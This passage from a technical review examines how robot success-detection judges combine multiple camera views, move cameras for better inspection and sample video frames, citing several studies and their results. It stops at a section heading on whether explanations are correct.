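A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an image supports success. It is the probability of getting that image from a successful attempt divided by the probability of getting it from a failed one. If the gripper completely hides the bowl and the image looks the same either way, the ratio is 1, so the image carries no information. Suppose two of three cameras are blocked like this, while the third has a clear view that favours failure by 9 to 1. If success and failure were equally likely beforehand, then

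odds of success = 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/9 = 1/9

The first factor is the starting odds, and the other three are the cameras' likelihood ratios. Odds of 1 to 9 mean a 10% chance of success. But if the judge answers "success" by default when it can't see, the vote is two to one for success.

Such a default can be reasonable for one camera. If 80% of attempts succeed, "success" is the best guess when the view is blocked. But that guess comes from the usual success rate, and a vote counts it twice as if it were new evidence. Multiplying the starting odds of 4 to 1 once by 1/9 gives the correct chance of success, 31%.

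Using probabilities instead of votes helps only if the probabilities from the blocked cameras accurately reflect their uncertainty. The next table again uses even starting odds, and the clear camera's estimate is a 10% chance of success.

| Rule | Blocked cameras report 50% | Blocked cameras report 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Depends on how the rule treats 50% | Success |
| Average of the probabilities | 37% | 57% |
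| Product of the odds | 10% | 64% |
| Use only the clear camera | 10% | 10% |

Multiplying the odds also assumes that the cameras provide independent evidence given the true outcome. Two cameras mounted side by side have nearly the same view, so if both make a carrot behind the bowl look as if it is inside, the second camera adds almost no evidence.

A stricter rule is to report failure if the view from any camera is judged a failure. This gives the right answer in the example, but it also rejects some successful attempts. If each of three cameras leads to a wrong rejection in 10% of successful attempts, and these errors are independent, the rule rejects 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of successful attempts.

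Merging the views therefore requires knowing which camera has a clear view of the inside of the bowl. If the camera positions are known, software can use the arm's joint readings to calculate whether the arm crosses the line from a camera to the bowl. Alternatively, the judge can first answer whether the inside of the bowl is visible, with "can't tell" as an allowed verdict. This is less reliable, because a model that describes an apple in an empty bowl may also wrongly report that its view is clear.

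Visibility alone isn't enough either. In the grapes episode, the first camera had a view of the grapes but couldn't show whether they were between the jaws or behind them. The check has to ask whether the camera can distinguish success from the likely failures. (A majority vote would have worked in that case, provided the judge read the other two views correctly.)

*Grounded World Model* (2026) scores each planned action from several cameras and averages the scores, which requires no retraining. It uses the averages to choose between plans rather than to judge finished attempts. With one of the cameras alone, the system completed 65 of 70 simulated tasks. All five failures involved a banana that looked small and distant from that camera, with the gripper's shadow on it. Averaging can correct such errors if the poor view gives an uncertain score and another camera gives a clear one.

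### Training a network to combine views

A network can learn how much to rely on each camera instead of following a fixed rule. Typically, it turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, which later layers combine into one verdict. A simpler version joins the images first. *WoVR+* (2026) vertically stacks one image from the robot's head and one from each wrist, then uses a small network to decide whether the task is complete. It trains a separate network for each task or stage.

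Such a network can learn that the head camera is uninformative when an arm covers the target, but only if its training data includes enough successes and failures where this happens. If nearly every blocked view in the data comes from a successful attempt, the network will learn to treat a blocked view as a sign of success. It may also need retraining when someone moves a camera.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) randomly removed some camera views during training so that its judge wouldn't depend too much on any one of them. This prepares a judge for a missing camera, but a blocked camera is harder to handle because it still supplies an image, which may look normal.

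### Reconstructing the scene in three dimensions

Software can also use several cameras to measure where things are. It needs each camera's position, direction and lens properties. The carrot's place in one image then defines a line through space that the carrot must lie on. A second camera's image defines another line, and the carrot is where the two meet. With depth cameras, the software can instead merge the measured surfaces into one model of the table. It can then use a rule to check whether the carrot's position is inside the bowl.

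A calibration error of one degree in a camera's direction makes an object 60 cm away appear about 1 cm out of place. That is usually acceptable for checking whether a carrot is in a bowl, but too large for checking whether a peg stopped 2 mm short. A wrist camera adds further error because the software has to calculate its position from the arm's joint readings. The software must also match objects between images, and if there are two similar carrots on the table, it may combine one camera's line of sight to the first carrot with the other camera's line of sight to the second.

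The main advantage of a reconstruction is that it can record which areas no camera has seen. The software divides the space into small cubes and marks each one as occupied, empty or unseen. It marks a cube as empty if a camera has measured a surface behind it. If the inside of the bowl is unseen, the software can return no verdict instead of defaulting to "success". This can fail with glass, which the software may mark as empty space.

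### Do extra cameras reduce wrong verdicts?

There is little direct evidence that combining wrist and external cameras improves judgments of task success. A proper test would have the same model judge the same attempts, under the same instructions, with and without a particular camera. It should use the best single camera for comparison. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) did this for questions about robot scenes by keeping the most informative external view. The test should also count false successes separately and record whether the gripper hid the outcome. Each of the available studies does only part of this.

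Robo-Dopamine provides the most relevant comparison. Tan and colleagues recorded 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. Their judge estimates progress from 0 to 1 throughout each attempt. It reports success if the final estimate is above 0.8 and the average over the last third is above 0.6.

| Task | Correct with one view | Correct with several views |
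|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 50 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Folding | 50 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Clearing | 51 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| All tasks | 83.9% | 92.8% |

Errors fell from 29 to 13. Even if the two sets of verdicts are treated as independent samples, the 9-point gain has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The team attributes the gain to occlusion, such as a hand covering the block during stacking, but didn't score hidden and visible outcomes separately. Some of the corrected errors may also have been confusions between partial success and failure, which would not change a yes/no verdict.

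I-FailSense gives a less favourable picture. Grislain and colleagues tested judges on 276 examples from DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, using an external camera with and without the wrist camera. In half of the examples, they paired a successful recording with the wrong instruction. The following error counts can be worked out from the precision and recall they report:

| Judge | False successes, external only | False successes, with wrist | False failures, external only | False failures, with wrist |
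|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense, trained on DROID | 29 | 29 | 51 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14 | 13 | 72 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 7 | 122 | 109 |
| PaliGemma2 3B | 85 | 99 | 42 | 35 |

Three of the four judges became more accurate overall, but almost entirely because they recognised more successes. Total false successes rose from 131 to 148. On a simulated dataset, adding the wrist camera lowered I-FailSense's accuracy from 90.6% to 88.2%. But these tests are weak evidence about occlusion, because the robot had always completed some task and the judge only had to notice that it was the wrong one. Joining the images may also have limited the benefit of the second view.

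Graesser and Xu present multi-view success detection as a strength of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, released in April 2026. In their example, the model uses several cameras to determine when a robot has put a blue pen into a black holder. It scored higher than its predecessor and Gemini 3.0 Flash on both single-view and multi-view success detection. But Google cautions that the two tests contain different examples, so single-view scores can't be compared with multi-view scores. The results show that the model judges success from several views better than the other two, but they don't show how much the extra views contributed.

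In FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.80 on the seven scored datasets with one camera view and 0.73 on the six with two or three. The multi-view group includes the difficult assembly clips, so the lower average doesn't mean that extra cameras made the model perform worse.

*MVR* (2026) tested a wrist camera less directly, by training policies on ten simulated tasks with rewards based partly on a VLM's scores. The policies' average success rate was about the same with the wrist camera added to the external views (0.51) as without it (0.54). Adding it improved results on tasks that depend on close contact, such as pulling out a peg, but slightly worsened them on some tasks that mainly require large arm movements. A policy's success rate also depends on how the policy learns, so these results don't show how many of the VLM's verdicts the wrist camera corrected.

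## Moving the camera to check the result

When none of the images shows the inside of the bowl, a robot can move a camera and look again. This is active inspection, and it can supply evidence that cropping or enlarging the old images cannot. It runs as a loop:

1. Start with a belief about the outcome, such as a 50% chance that the carrot is in the bowl.
2. Score the viewpoints that the camera could move to.
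3. Move to the best one and take a picture.
4. Update the belief.
5. Stop if the belief is strong enough for a verdict or if no remaining view is worth the trip. Otherwise go back to step 2.

### Scoring a viewpoint

The usual score is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If *p* is the chance of success, then

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the outcome is certain. The rule is to pick the viewpoint with the highest

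score = entropy now − expected entropy after looking − cost of moving

Suppose the odds are even and a view gives the right answer 60% of the time, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. After looking, the judge is 60% sure of one outcome. The entropy is then 0.97 bits, so the view has gained only 0.03. The table compares this with other views, charging 0.02 bits for each second of travel. (The travel times and the charge are made up.)

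| How often the view gives the right answer | Entropy after looking | Gain | Travel time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1 s | −0.02 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 s | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 3 s | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 6 s | 0.59 |

Here, the best view is worth the longest camera move. But the first column depends on the judge as well as the camera position, so if a model misreads bowls, even a perfect view of the bowl may belong in the 60% row.

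Suppose two camera views each give the right answer 95% of the time. If they agree, and the camera moved far enough between them for their errors to be independent, the judge's confidence rises from 95% to 99.7%.

Choosing camera views by how much they lower expected entropy can favour views that make no difference to the verdict. For example, if 90% of attempts succeed, a view that is right 60% of the time lowers expected entropy slightly. But even if the picture suggests failure, the chance of success only drops to 86%, so the verdict stays "success".

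*Nonmyopic View Planning for Active Object Detection* (Atanasov, Sankaran and colleagues, 2013) avoids this by minimising the penalty for moving plus the expected penalty for a wrong decision. False positives and false negatives can have different penalties, which is useful when a false success would do more harm than a false failure. Each look also has a small fixed penalty, because otherwise the camera could stay in one place and take pictures forever.

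Atanasov and colleagues' method plans several views ahead. They point out that choosing only the best next view can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. For example, a first view might give no information about the carrot but show which side of the bowl is clear. They used a depth camera on a robot's wrist to identify objects and their orientations, and planning ahead did better than choosing one view at a time.

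### Choosing views to detect failures

Saran, Lakic and colleagues (2017), in *Viewpoint Selection for Visual Failure Detection*, applied viewpoint selection directly to detecting success and failure. One arm of a robot tried to insert the screw on a table leg into a hole in the tabletop, and the other arm then photographed the result from 18 close viewpoints and one view of the whole scene. Of the robot's 39 attempts, 19 succeeded. The team trained a separate classifier for each viewpoint and tested it on attempts it had not been trained on.

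The best viewpoint gave 91.7% accuracy, the 18 close viewpoints averaged 71.3%, and the general view gave 63.9%. The 91.7% is probably a little too high, because the team picked the best of many views using the same scores it reported. But two quite different kinds of classifier did best on the same two views, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

This first experiment doesn't require a camera that moves. If the same view is best every time, a laboratory can put a fixed camera there. Moving becomes useful when the best view changes between attempts, so Saran and colleagues also placed obstacles in different positions around the table and developed a two-stage method:

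1. The camera takes a first picture from a standard viewpoint.
2. Using that picture, a set of small models predicts which viewpoint's classifier is most likely to be right on this attempt.
3. The camera moves to that viewpoint, and its classifier gives the verdict.

The standard viewpoint is the one whose pictures best predict how well the other viewpoints will do. Training the method required labelled attempts photographed from every viewpoint.

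They also tested the method on photographs that a small four-rotor drone took from five positions around a parked car. The task was to tell whether a person beside the car was pulling the door handle or just standing there, so this didn't test the robot's own success.

| Test | Number of trials | Best fixed viewpoint | Gain from the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw insertion with obstacles, first classifier | 40 | 69.0% | 3.5 points |
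| Screw insertion with obstacles, second classifier | 40 | 69.5% | 11 points |
| Person beside a car | 68 | 74.4% | 4.9 points |

In the screw tests, these gains amount to between one and five attempts. The car result is uncertain too, because the best fixed viewpoint averaged 77–78% over repeated runs, close to the two-stage method's 79.2%. A randomly chosen viewpoint averaged 67.3%. The evidence is stronger for choosing one good viewpoint in advance than for choosing a new one on each attempt.

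### Letting a vision-language model choose the view

Saran's method needs new training data for each task. A VLM can instead use the current image to suggest where to move the camera, as in *AP-VLM* (Sripada, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The system draws a grid of numbered points over the wrist camera's image. If GPT-4o can't answer a question such as "What is inside the mug?", it picks a point, the arm moves there, and GPT-4o tries again, up to ten times.

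GPT-4o never answered correctly without moving the camera. With an upright tin, it succeeded in all ten trials using only a flat grid. With a tilted mug, the best version used a three-dimensional grid and let the model tilt the camera about one axis, and it succeeded in five of ten trials. Allowing tilts about a second axis reduced this to one in ten, because the model often added unnecessary rotations.

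Sripada and colleagues also compared their moving-camera system with one that used photographs from five fixed positions. In three scenes with an object in a cup or mug, the moving-camera system answered correctly in 11 of 15 trials and the fixed-position system in none. Identifying what is in a mug is similar to checking whether a carrot is in a bowl, although no robot had tried to place the objects in these tests.

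*Toward Ambulatory Vision* (Koo, Choi et al., 2025) trains a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose a better view in one move. The model receives an image and a question, then returns three numbers: how far to turn, how far to move forward and how far to turn again. A second model answers the question from the new view. The first model learned from examples of correct moves in simulated rooms, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded moves leading to a right answer.

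| View given to the answering model | Simulated rooms | Scans of real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 42.4% | 58.7% |
| After a move by the untrained model | 50.2% | 55.0% |
| After a move by GPT-5 | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| After a move by the trained model | 83.7% | 70.7% |
| Ideal view | 84.9% | 78.1% |

The simulated scores measure accuracy, while the real-room scores come from another model that graded free-form answers. The trained model's moves were almost as useful as the ideal view in the simulated rooms, but the untrained model's moves lowered the score in the real rooms. The answering model received only the new image, so a bad move lost whatever the first image had shown. A judge should therefore keep the earlier images, which it can combine as it would images from several fixed cameras.

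The camera in these tests stayed at a constant height and tilt, so it could look around a room but not down into a bowl. *I-Perceive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its model takes the current image, any earlier images and an instruction about what to look at, and returns a full camera position and direction in 1.1 to 1.3 seconds. When people and GPT-5.4 ranked the resulting views, they preferred them to each competing method's views in 87.5–94.1% of comparisons. Higher-ranked views should help a judge, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure how many verdicts they would correct.

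VAP-TAMP, a system for household robots, comes closest to the complete loop. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system uses a VLM to check the effects of each action. After a robot puts down a cup, for example, the system prompts the VLM with five versions of the same question, such as "Is the cup resting on the table surface?" If the answers agree, the system also uses the VLM to assess whether the view is good enough to decide. If the answers disagree or the view isn't good enough, the system gets a suggested direction from the VLM, moves the robot and repeats the check.

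Across 100 real trials, the robot completed 88% of its tasks, compared with 76% for OK-Robot, which can respond to failures but doesn't move to get a better view. The two systems differ in other ways, and Oloo and colleagues don't report how often either one judged an action correctly. They find that asking the model for a direction takes fewer views than going through a preset list of viewpoints, which took 4.35 views on average.

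The stopping rule has two weaknesses. Five matching answers show that the wording made no difference, but a model that misreads the image can give the same wrong answer five times. And if the robot uses all its allowed views, the system returns the latest majority answer instead of "can't tell".

A judge that is confidently wrong won't look again. In one of *World Action Agent*'s failures, the robot left a bowl near the edge of a plate, and the VLM described the bowl as centred and the task as complete. Taking an inspection picture after every attempt, regardless of the judge's verdict, ensures a second look, though the judge may misread that picture too.

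### When extra views don't help

Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2026), in *More Views, More Problems?*, tested several ways of using a moving wrist camera to describe tools. They compared a description from a fixed top view with the best description from any other view, the average score over all views, and a summary that GPT-4.1 wrote from all the descriptions.

With Qwen 2.5 VL, the best view improved the description for up to 70% of the real tools. In one case, the model described "metal tweezers" from the best view and "metal tongs" from the top view. But the team found the best view by scoring every description against the correct one, which a robot can't do. The result is an upper limit on what choosing a view could achieve, and some of the improvement comes from having many descriptions to pick from.

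The average over all views was often worse than the top view. The summaries usually beat the average but not the best view, and with 3D-printed copies of the tools they could be badly wrong. One summary described a wing nut as a boat propeller. A judge that combines several poor views can therefore make a confident mistake.

*PInVerify* (Jiang, 2026) found no reliable gain from choosing camera views. The benchmark has 3,000 simulated cases in which a model must decide whether an object matches a description, such as a blue mug with white flowers. A third of the objects match, a third are different objects of the same kind, and a third are of another kind. The camera can view each object from up to six directions. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

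| Views | Overall accuracy | Matching objects accepted | Similar objects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view | 84.4% | 65.2% | 91.8% |
| More views, random direction | 84.9% | 59.2% | 96.5% |
| More views, farthest from earlier ones | 84.8% | 59.2% | 96.4% |
| More views, chosen by the model | 85.0% | 59.6% | 96.5% |

The overall differences are within the 1.3-point margin of error. Balanced accuracy, which isn't inflated by the two thirds of objects that don't match, falls from 0.80 with one view to 0.79 with views the model chose.

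Jiang's results suggest several reasons for this:

- **Good starting views.** Every case starts from a direction in which the object is visible, so the first image often contains enough evidence.
- **Misreading.** The model checks a list of attributes in each view, and every extra view is another chance to find a false mismatch. In 83% of the matching objects that it wrongly rejected after choosing its own views, the main cause was an attribute that it had seen and misjudged. Missing evidence was the main cause in only 8%.
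- **Poor object detection.** The system uses a separate detector to find the object in each image. Replacing the detector's output with the object's true location raised one-view accuracy to 87.5%, a bigger gain than any of the strategies for choosing views achieved.
- **Wasted moves.** When the model chose the direction, 1,787 of its 4,012 moves failed, either because something blocked the way or because the new position hardly showed the object.
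- **Early stopping.** The system looked beyond the first view in only 38.4% of cases, so the choice of direction couldn't affect the rest.

The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters, and a stronger one might misread less and choose better. The starting views may explain much of the difference from Koo's results, because Koo's tests began with the object out of sight. A bowl hidden by a gripper is more like Koo's case, while a peg that is visible but hard to judge is more like Jiang's. For the peg, a model that reads images more accurately may help more than a second viewpoint.

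### Better task performance is different from a better verdict

Many studies of moving cameras measure how often the robot completes its task. AV-ALOHA (University of California, Davis) and Vision in Action both let a policy control a movable camera while the robot works. ActiveVLA instead selects views from a reconstruction of the scene.

*Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) has one robot arm hold a camera while the other grasps. The full system succeeded in 94% of grasps, compared with 64% with a fixed camera. The experiment didn't test whether the moving camera would also help a judge recognise the remaining failures.

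A robot can still fail a task after its camera regains sight of the target. In *Recovering the View*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) blocked the camera's view of the target at various points during simulated two-arm tasks. Their policy, which controls both the camera and the arms, completed 69.7% of tasks when the blockages came at the same stages as in training, but 20.3% when they came at unexpected times and could be more frequent.

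Luo and colleagues measure the camera's contribution by comparing how much of the target is visible from its new position with how much would have been visible from its old position at the same moment. A similar test would work for judges, with the same model judging each attempt from both positions. The difference in errors would show how much moving the camera helped.

*ActiveArena* (2026) separates failures in which the robot never saw all the relevant objects from failures in which its last image showed them all. Sorting a judge's errors this way would show whether to improve the camera's movements or the model.

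### Time, collisions and reach

Taking two extra views at five seconds each would add almost three hours to the judging of 1,000 attempts. A robot can save time by taking them only when the judge is unsure, but it will then miss the errors the judge makes confidently.

Moving the camera can also change the result. For example, an arm that reaches around a bowl may knock it over. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a survey, recommends weighing the expected benefit of a view against time, energy, the risk of collision and whether the robot can make the move. It also warns that vibration and motion blur can spoil the picture, so the arm may have to settle before the camera takes it.

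Some positions GPT-4o chose in *AP-VLM* were beyond the arm's reach. *I-Perceive* can detect that a suggested position would cause a collision but can't correct it. A separate motion planner therefore has to reject such positions before the robot moves.

There may be no useful view from any position the camera can reach. To see any of the floor of a mug 8 cm wide and 10 cm deep, a camera must look down at least 51 degrees below horizontal. If a shelf leaves only 8 cm of space above the rim, the lens can be at most about 10 cm from the rim along that line of sight. A wrist camera with fingers that extend 10 cm in front of it probably won't fit.

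A wrist camera also has a blind spot that no arm movement can remove, because it always views the fingers from the same side. To see the far side of a held object, the robot needs an external camera, a mirror or a camera on a second arm. Otherwise it has to turn the object in its grip or put it down.

No viewpoint shows the patch under a fingertip, the inner layers of a folded towel or the bottom of a peg in a closed hole, and a picture can't show how tight a screw is. In these cases, every viewpoint may leave the odds almost unchanged, so the camera would stay where it is under the selection rule.

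## The final frame, the full video and the moment of failure

A picture taken after an attempt shows where things ended up but not how they got there, whatever the camera angle. For many instructions that is enough. If a robot has to put a carrot in a bowl, a clear final frame shows whether it succeeded, as long as its arm has moved out of the way. Success on other instructions depends on what happened during the attempt or on how the scene looked at the start.

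| Instruction | What the final frame can miss | Frames that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the carrot in the bowl | Nothing, if the view is clear | The last one |
| The same, but the arm ends over the bowl | Where the carrot is | The release, or one after the arm moves away |
| Move the banana to the left | Where the banana was before | The first and the last |
| Shake the bottle and put it back | Whether the robot shook it | Several in quick succession |
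| Carry the cup without spilling | Water that landed out of view | The whole journey |
| Fetch the salt without touching the vase | A touch that left the vase in place | The arm's closest approach |
| Move the toy without dropping it | A drop, if the robot picked the toy up again | The drop |

The last three rows contain a rule about the process. Without such a rule, it may be unclear whether dropping an object matters. Chen defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt, so a robot that drops a carrot, picks it up and puts it in the bowl has arguably succeeded. Under FailBench's rule for BotFails, the same attempt would be a failure if even one frame were labelled as an anomaly. A judge therefore needs to know which rule applies.

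### The chance of catching a brief event

Many judges receive a few evenly spaced frames instead of the whole recording. If *n* frames cover an attempt of *T* seconds, including its first and last moments, the gap between frames is *T*/(*n* − 1). An event that is visible for *d* seconds and starts at a random point in a gap then appears in a frame with

probability = *d* × (*n* − 1) / *T*

up to a maximum of 1. For an event visible for half a second in a 30-second attempt, this gives:

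| Frames | Gap | Chance of catching the event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 s | 5% |
| 8 | 4.3 s | 12% |
| 10 | 3.3 s | 15% |
| 32 | 0.97 s | 52% |
| 61 | 0.5 s | 100% |

The rows for 4, 10 and 32 frames match what the newer general models, RoboJev and some of FailBench's judges received.

Sampled frames are much more likely to reveal an event if it leaves a visible trace. A carrot falls in a fraction of a second, but if it then lies on the table for four seconds before the robot picks it up again, at least one of ten frames will show it there. With four frames, the chance of seeing it there is 40%. If the carrot stays on the table, the final frame will show it.

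A lasting trace also lets software find the moment of the drop with only a few extra frames. If the gripper holds the carrot in one frame and is empty in the next, the software can check a frame halfway between them, then repeat this in whichever half contains the change. Three extra frames narrow a gap of 3.3 seconds to 0.4. This doesn't work if the robot has picked the carrot up again by the next frame, because both frames then show the carrot in the gripper.

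Repeated motion is harder still to judge, since one frame of a bottle in mid-air can't show that the robot is shaking it. Evenly spaced frames can also hide the motion. If the robot shakes the bottle 1.5 times per second and the frames are 3⅓ seconds apart, the bottle completes five shakes between frames and is in the same position every time. Following the motion takes more than two frames per shake, which here means more than three frames per second.

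### How much earlier frames help

When Chen gave RoboJev only the final images of attempts from unseen laboratories, its AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.890 when it also had the earlier frames. This means it ranked 22% of success-failure pairs wrongly, up from 11%. RoboJev's training had included examples with only final images, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the drop.

Brief events probably don't explain most of it either, because ten frames miss most of them. Earlier frames also show where each object started, which one the robot picked up and what the arm later blocked from view.

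Adding still more frames brought a smaller gain. The general model that RoboJev started from had an AUROC of 0.880 on the unseen laboratories with four frames and 0.900 with ten. Chen also changed the wording of the prompt, so the extra frames may not account for the whole gain. On the familiar SO-101 arm, the same model's AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.979, although the ten-frame version also included final images from two more cameras. Going from one frame to a few seems to matter more than going from a few to ten, at least for the tasks in these tests. Tasks that involve spilling or shaking might give a different result.

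Giving a model more frames doesn't help if it misreads the ones it already has. In one FailBench recording, a robot drops an apple about 63 seconds into the attempt, while moving it to a bowl. The bowl is empty in every later frame, including the last, which alone would have been enough to reject the attempt. Navasardyan and colleagues report that Gemma-4-31B still answered "success", and that when it checked its own answer, it described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl.

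Navasardyan and colleagues suspect that such judges score the approach instead of the outcome. In another recording, the robot carried a bolt to its hole and turned it halfway, and the model counted it as inserted. The model also passed attempts in which success was impossible because a bowl was upside down throughout or a knife lay across the opening. These examples come from the team's informal inspection, so they don't show how common the error is.

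Video could make this error worse. If a robot takes 28 seconds to bring a carrot to a bowl and the recording ends two seconds later, 93% of the frames show the approach. One precaution is to ask separately what the final frame shows in the bowl and whether anything went wrong on the way, so that a convincing approach isn't counted as success when the bowl is empty.

### What video costs

Google DeepMind switched from snapshots to raw video with Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. Hansen and Xu report that the model had the highest success-detection accuracy of those they compared, with both images and video. Because that ranking compares models, it doesn't show how many verdicts the switch to video corrected.

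Video takes more computing. RoboJev needs about 0.26 seconds per verdict on one H100, a data-centre chip, and Chen puts the cost at $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, not counting fetching and decoding the recordings. A 30-second video at 30 frames per second has 900 frames, 90 times as many as RoboJev takes from its main camera. If time and cost grew in proportion, a verdict would take 23 seconds and 1,000 of them would cost $17. That is affordable for sorting recordings overnight but slow if the verdict determines whether a waiting robot tries again. At two frames per second, a verdict would take about 1.6 seconds, and at least one frame would fall within any half-second event.

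Most of those 900 frames are irrelevant, and a judge has to notice a half-second slip that occupies only 15 of them. Cutting a recording down to the decisive seconds might help, as cropping the images did in FailBench, but FailBench didn't test this.

Some models, such as Robometer-4B, accept a full video but use only a sample of its frames. In Chen's tests, Robometer-4B received the full video and still had a lower AUROC than the newer general models given four frames.

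### Measuring whether a judge found the moment

Before a recording can be cut to the decisive seconds, a person or program has to find them. Researchers score this in several ways. The simplest is to measure the time between the predicted moment and the labelled one. Another is to count a prediction as right if it falls within a labelled interval. If the judge also predicts an interval, researchers can calculate the overlap as they do for cloth outlines, dividing the seconds inside both intervals by the seconds inside at least one.

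For example, a carrot slips out of the gripper 12 seconds into a 30-second attempt, and the robot continues with an empty gripper until it stops at 16 seconds. A person labels the failure as lasting from 12 to 16 seconds.

| Prediction | Distance between starts | Start inside the labelled interval? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–16 s | 0 s | yes | 1.00 |
| 14–18 s | 2 s | yes | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 13 s, a single moment | 1 s | yes | 0 |
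| 0–30 s, the whole attempt | 12 s | no | 4/30 = 0.13 |

The single moment would be good enough for examining the slip more closely, but it scores zero on overlap because it has no length. The second prediction counts as correct under the interval rule even though it misses the slip itself.

Labelling intervals requires someone to go through the recordings frame by frame. BotFails has such labels for its 144 test attempts, in which a person steering a low-cost arm deliberately caused anomalies during kitchen tasks. On FailBench's single verdict per attempt, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75, Gemini 3 Flash 0.67 and the average judge 0.61. The original BotFails labels could also be used to test timing, but accuracy per frame would be a poor score, because if an anomaly lasts one second of a 30-second attempt, a judge that never reports anything is right about 97% of the frames.

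### Progress scores that fall when something goes wrong

One way to find the moment of failure is to score progress throughout the attempt and look for a drop. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM with four billion parameters to give each frame a progress score between 0 and 1. For successful demonstrations, the target score for frame *t* of *T* is *t*/*T*, which rises steadily to 1.

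Failed attempts have no such target, because progress can rise and fall, and labelling every frame by hand is expensive. The team therefore also trained the model to compare two recordings and pick the one that shows the instruction being carried out better. Some pairs contain a success and a failure, and others include a recording of the wrong task. In the remaining pairs, one recording plays forward and the other runs partly in reverse, and the target scores fall during the reversed part.

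A common test of progress scores is how closely they follow time in successful recordings, but a score that measured only elapsed time would get a perfect result. A harder test is whether the final scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. Liang and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

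| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation with time hardly changed, while τ doubled.

In one of the team's examples, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's score climbs during the approach and falls sharply at the drop, while RoboReward, an earlier model, keeps giving a high score. Training on reversed video may not prepare a model equally well for every failure, because a reversed recording shows the arm undoing its own movements, whereas in a real drop the object falls while the arm carries on.

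A judge that uses these scores has to consider more than the last one. Suppose a robot drops a toy and picks it up again, and the scores for the attempt are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The final score suggests success. The attempt would also pass Robo-Dopamine's rule, because the last third of the scores averages 0.75, above the required 0.6. If the instruction was to move the toy without dropping it, the judge should also check the largest fall in score from an earlier peak, which here is 0.4.

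Liang and colleagues tested failure detection on 100 attempts at seven tasks, 70 of which failed. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too early. The detector checked for inconsistencies in the scores over time. Its average F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward-4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. It did best on moving a banana (0.94) and worst on folding a towel (0.58), though there were only about 14 attempts per task. The F1 score also doesn't measure timing, so a detector could get a perfect score even if it marked every drop ten seconds too late.

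Robometer calculates each score from a sample of frames that always includes the first and the newest. A spill can therefore lower the score when it appears, but later samples may leave out the frame that showed it. Liang and colleagues warn that the model has trouble retaining information about specific events in long tasks. It also can't detect a weak grip until the effect becomes visible.

### Checking one step at a time

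*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) looks for the failed step first and then for its cause. The system turns the robot's images, sounds and gripper readings into short text descriptions of which objects are where. It saves a description whenever the relations between objects change, a sound starts or stops, or a step of the plan ends, rather than at fixed intervals, so a brief event that it detects can't fall between samples.

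GPT-4, which was the language model in these tests, then works through the plan:

1. For each step, it answers whether the text from the end of that step shows that the robot achieved it.
2. At the first "no", it receives the earlier texts and explains what went wrong.
3. If every step passes but the task still failed, it compares the plan with the final state to find a mistake in the plan.

In one simulated example, a robot has to boil water. The check fails at 44 seconds, when the robot tries to put a pot on the stove with nothing in its gripper. The earlier texts show that it dropped the pot at 36 seconds. Either time could reasonably be called the moment of failure, so a timing test has to specify whether the correct answer is the time of the cause or of the first failed step.

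Liu and colleagues counted a predicted time as correct if it fell within the labelled interval, and had people judge the explanations. The table covers execution failures, such as a dropped object, but not mistakes in the plan.

| Version | Setting | Time right | Explanation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Simulation | 96.0% | 88.4% |
| Without the step-by-step questions | Simulation | 62.8% | 46.5% |
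| Full system | Real robot | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Without the step-by-step questions | Real robot | 81.3% | 43.8% |

GPT-4 did much worse when asked for an explanation directly, without checking the steps first, although it had the same summary of the attempt. This suggests that a judge needs help finding the relevant moment even when its input contains it. For the full system, the real-robot percentages correspond to 15 and 11 out of 16 failures, so they are rough. In simulation, the system also received the true identity and state of every object. All the attempts had failed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the step-by-step questions would find a fault in a successful attempt.

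Hansen and Xu tested whether Gemini Robotics ER 2 could find the video frame in which a critical event takes place, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, and its predictions were off by 0.96 seconds on average. If coffee flows at 20 ml per second, an error of that size changes the amount poured by about 19 ml. Some errors could also be much larger, since nine predictions off by 0.1 seconds and one off by 8.7 seconds would average 0.96. The announcement describes the test as a way to time the switch between tasks as well as to verify success, so the result may not apply to unexpected slips.

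### Are the explanations right when the verdict is?

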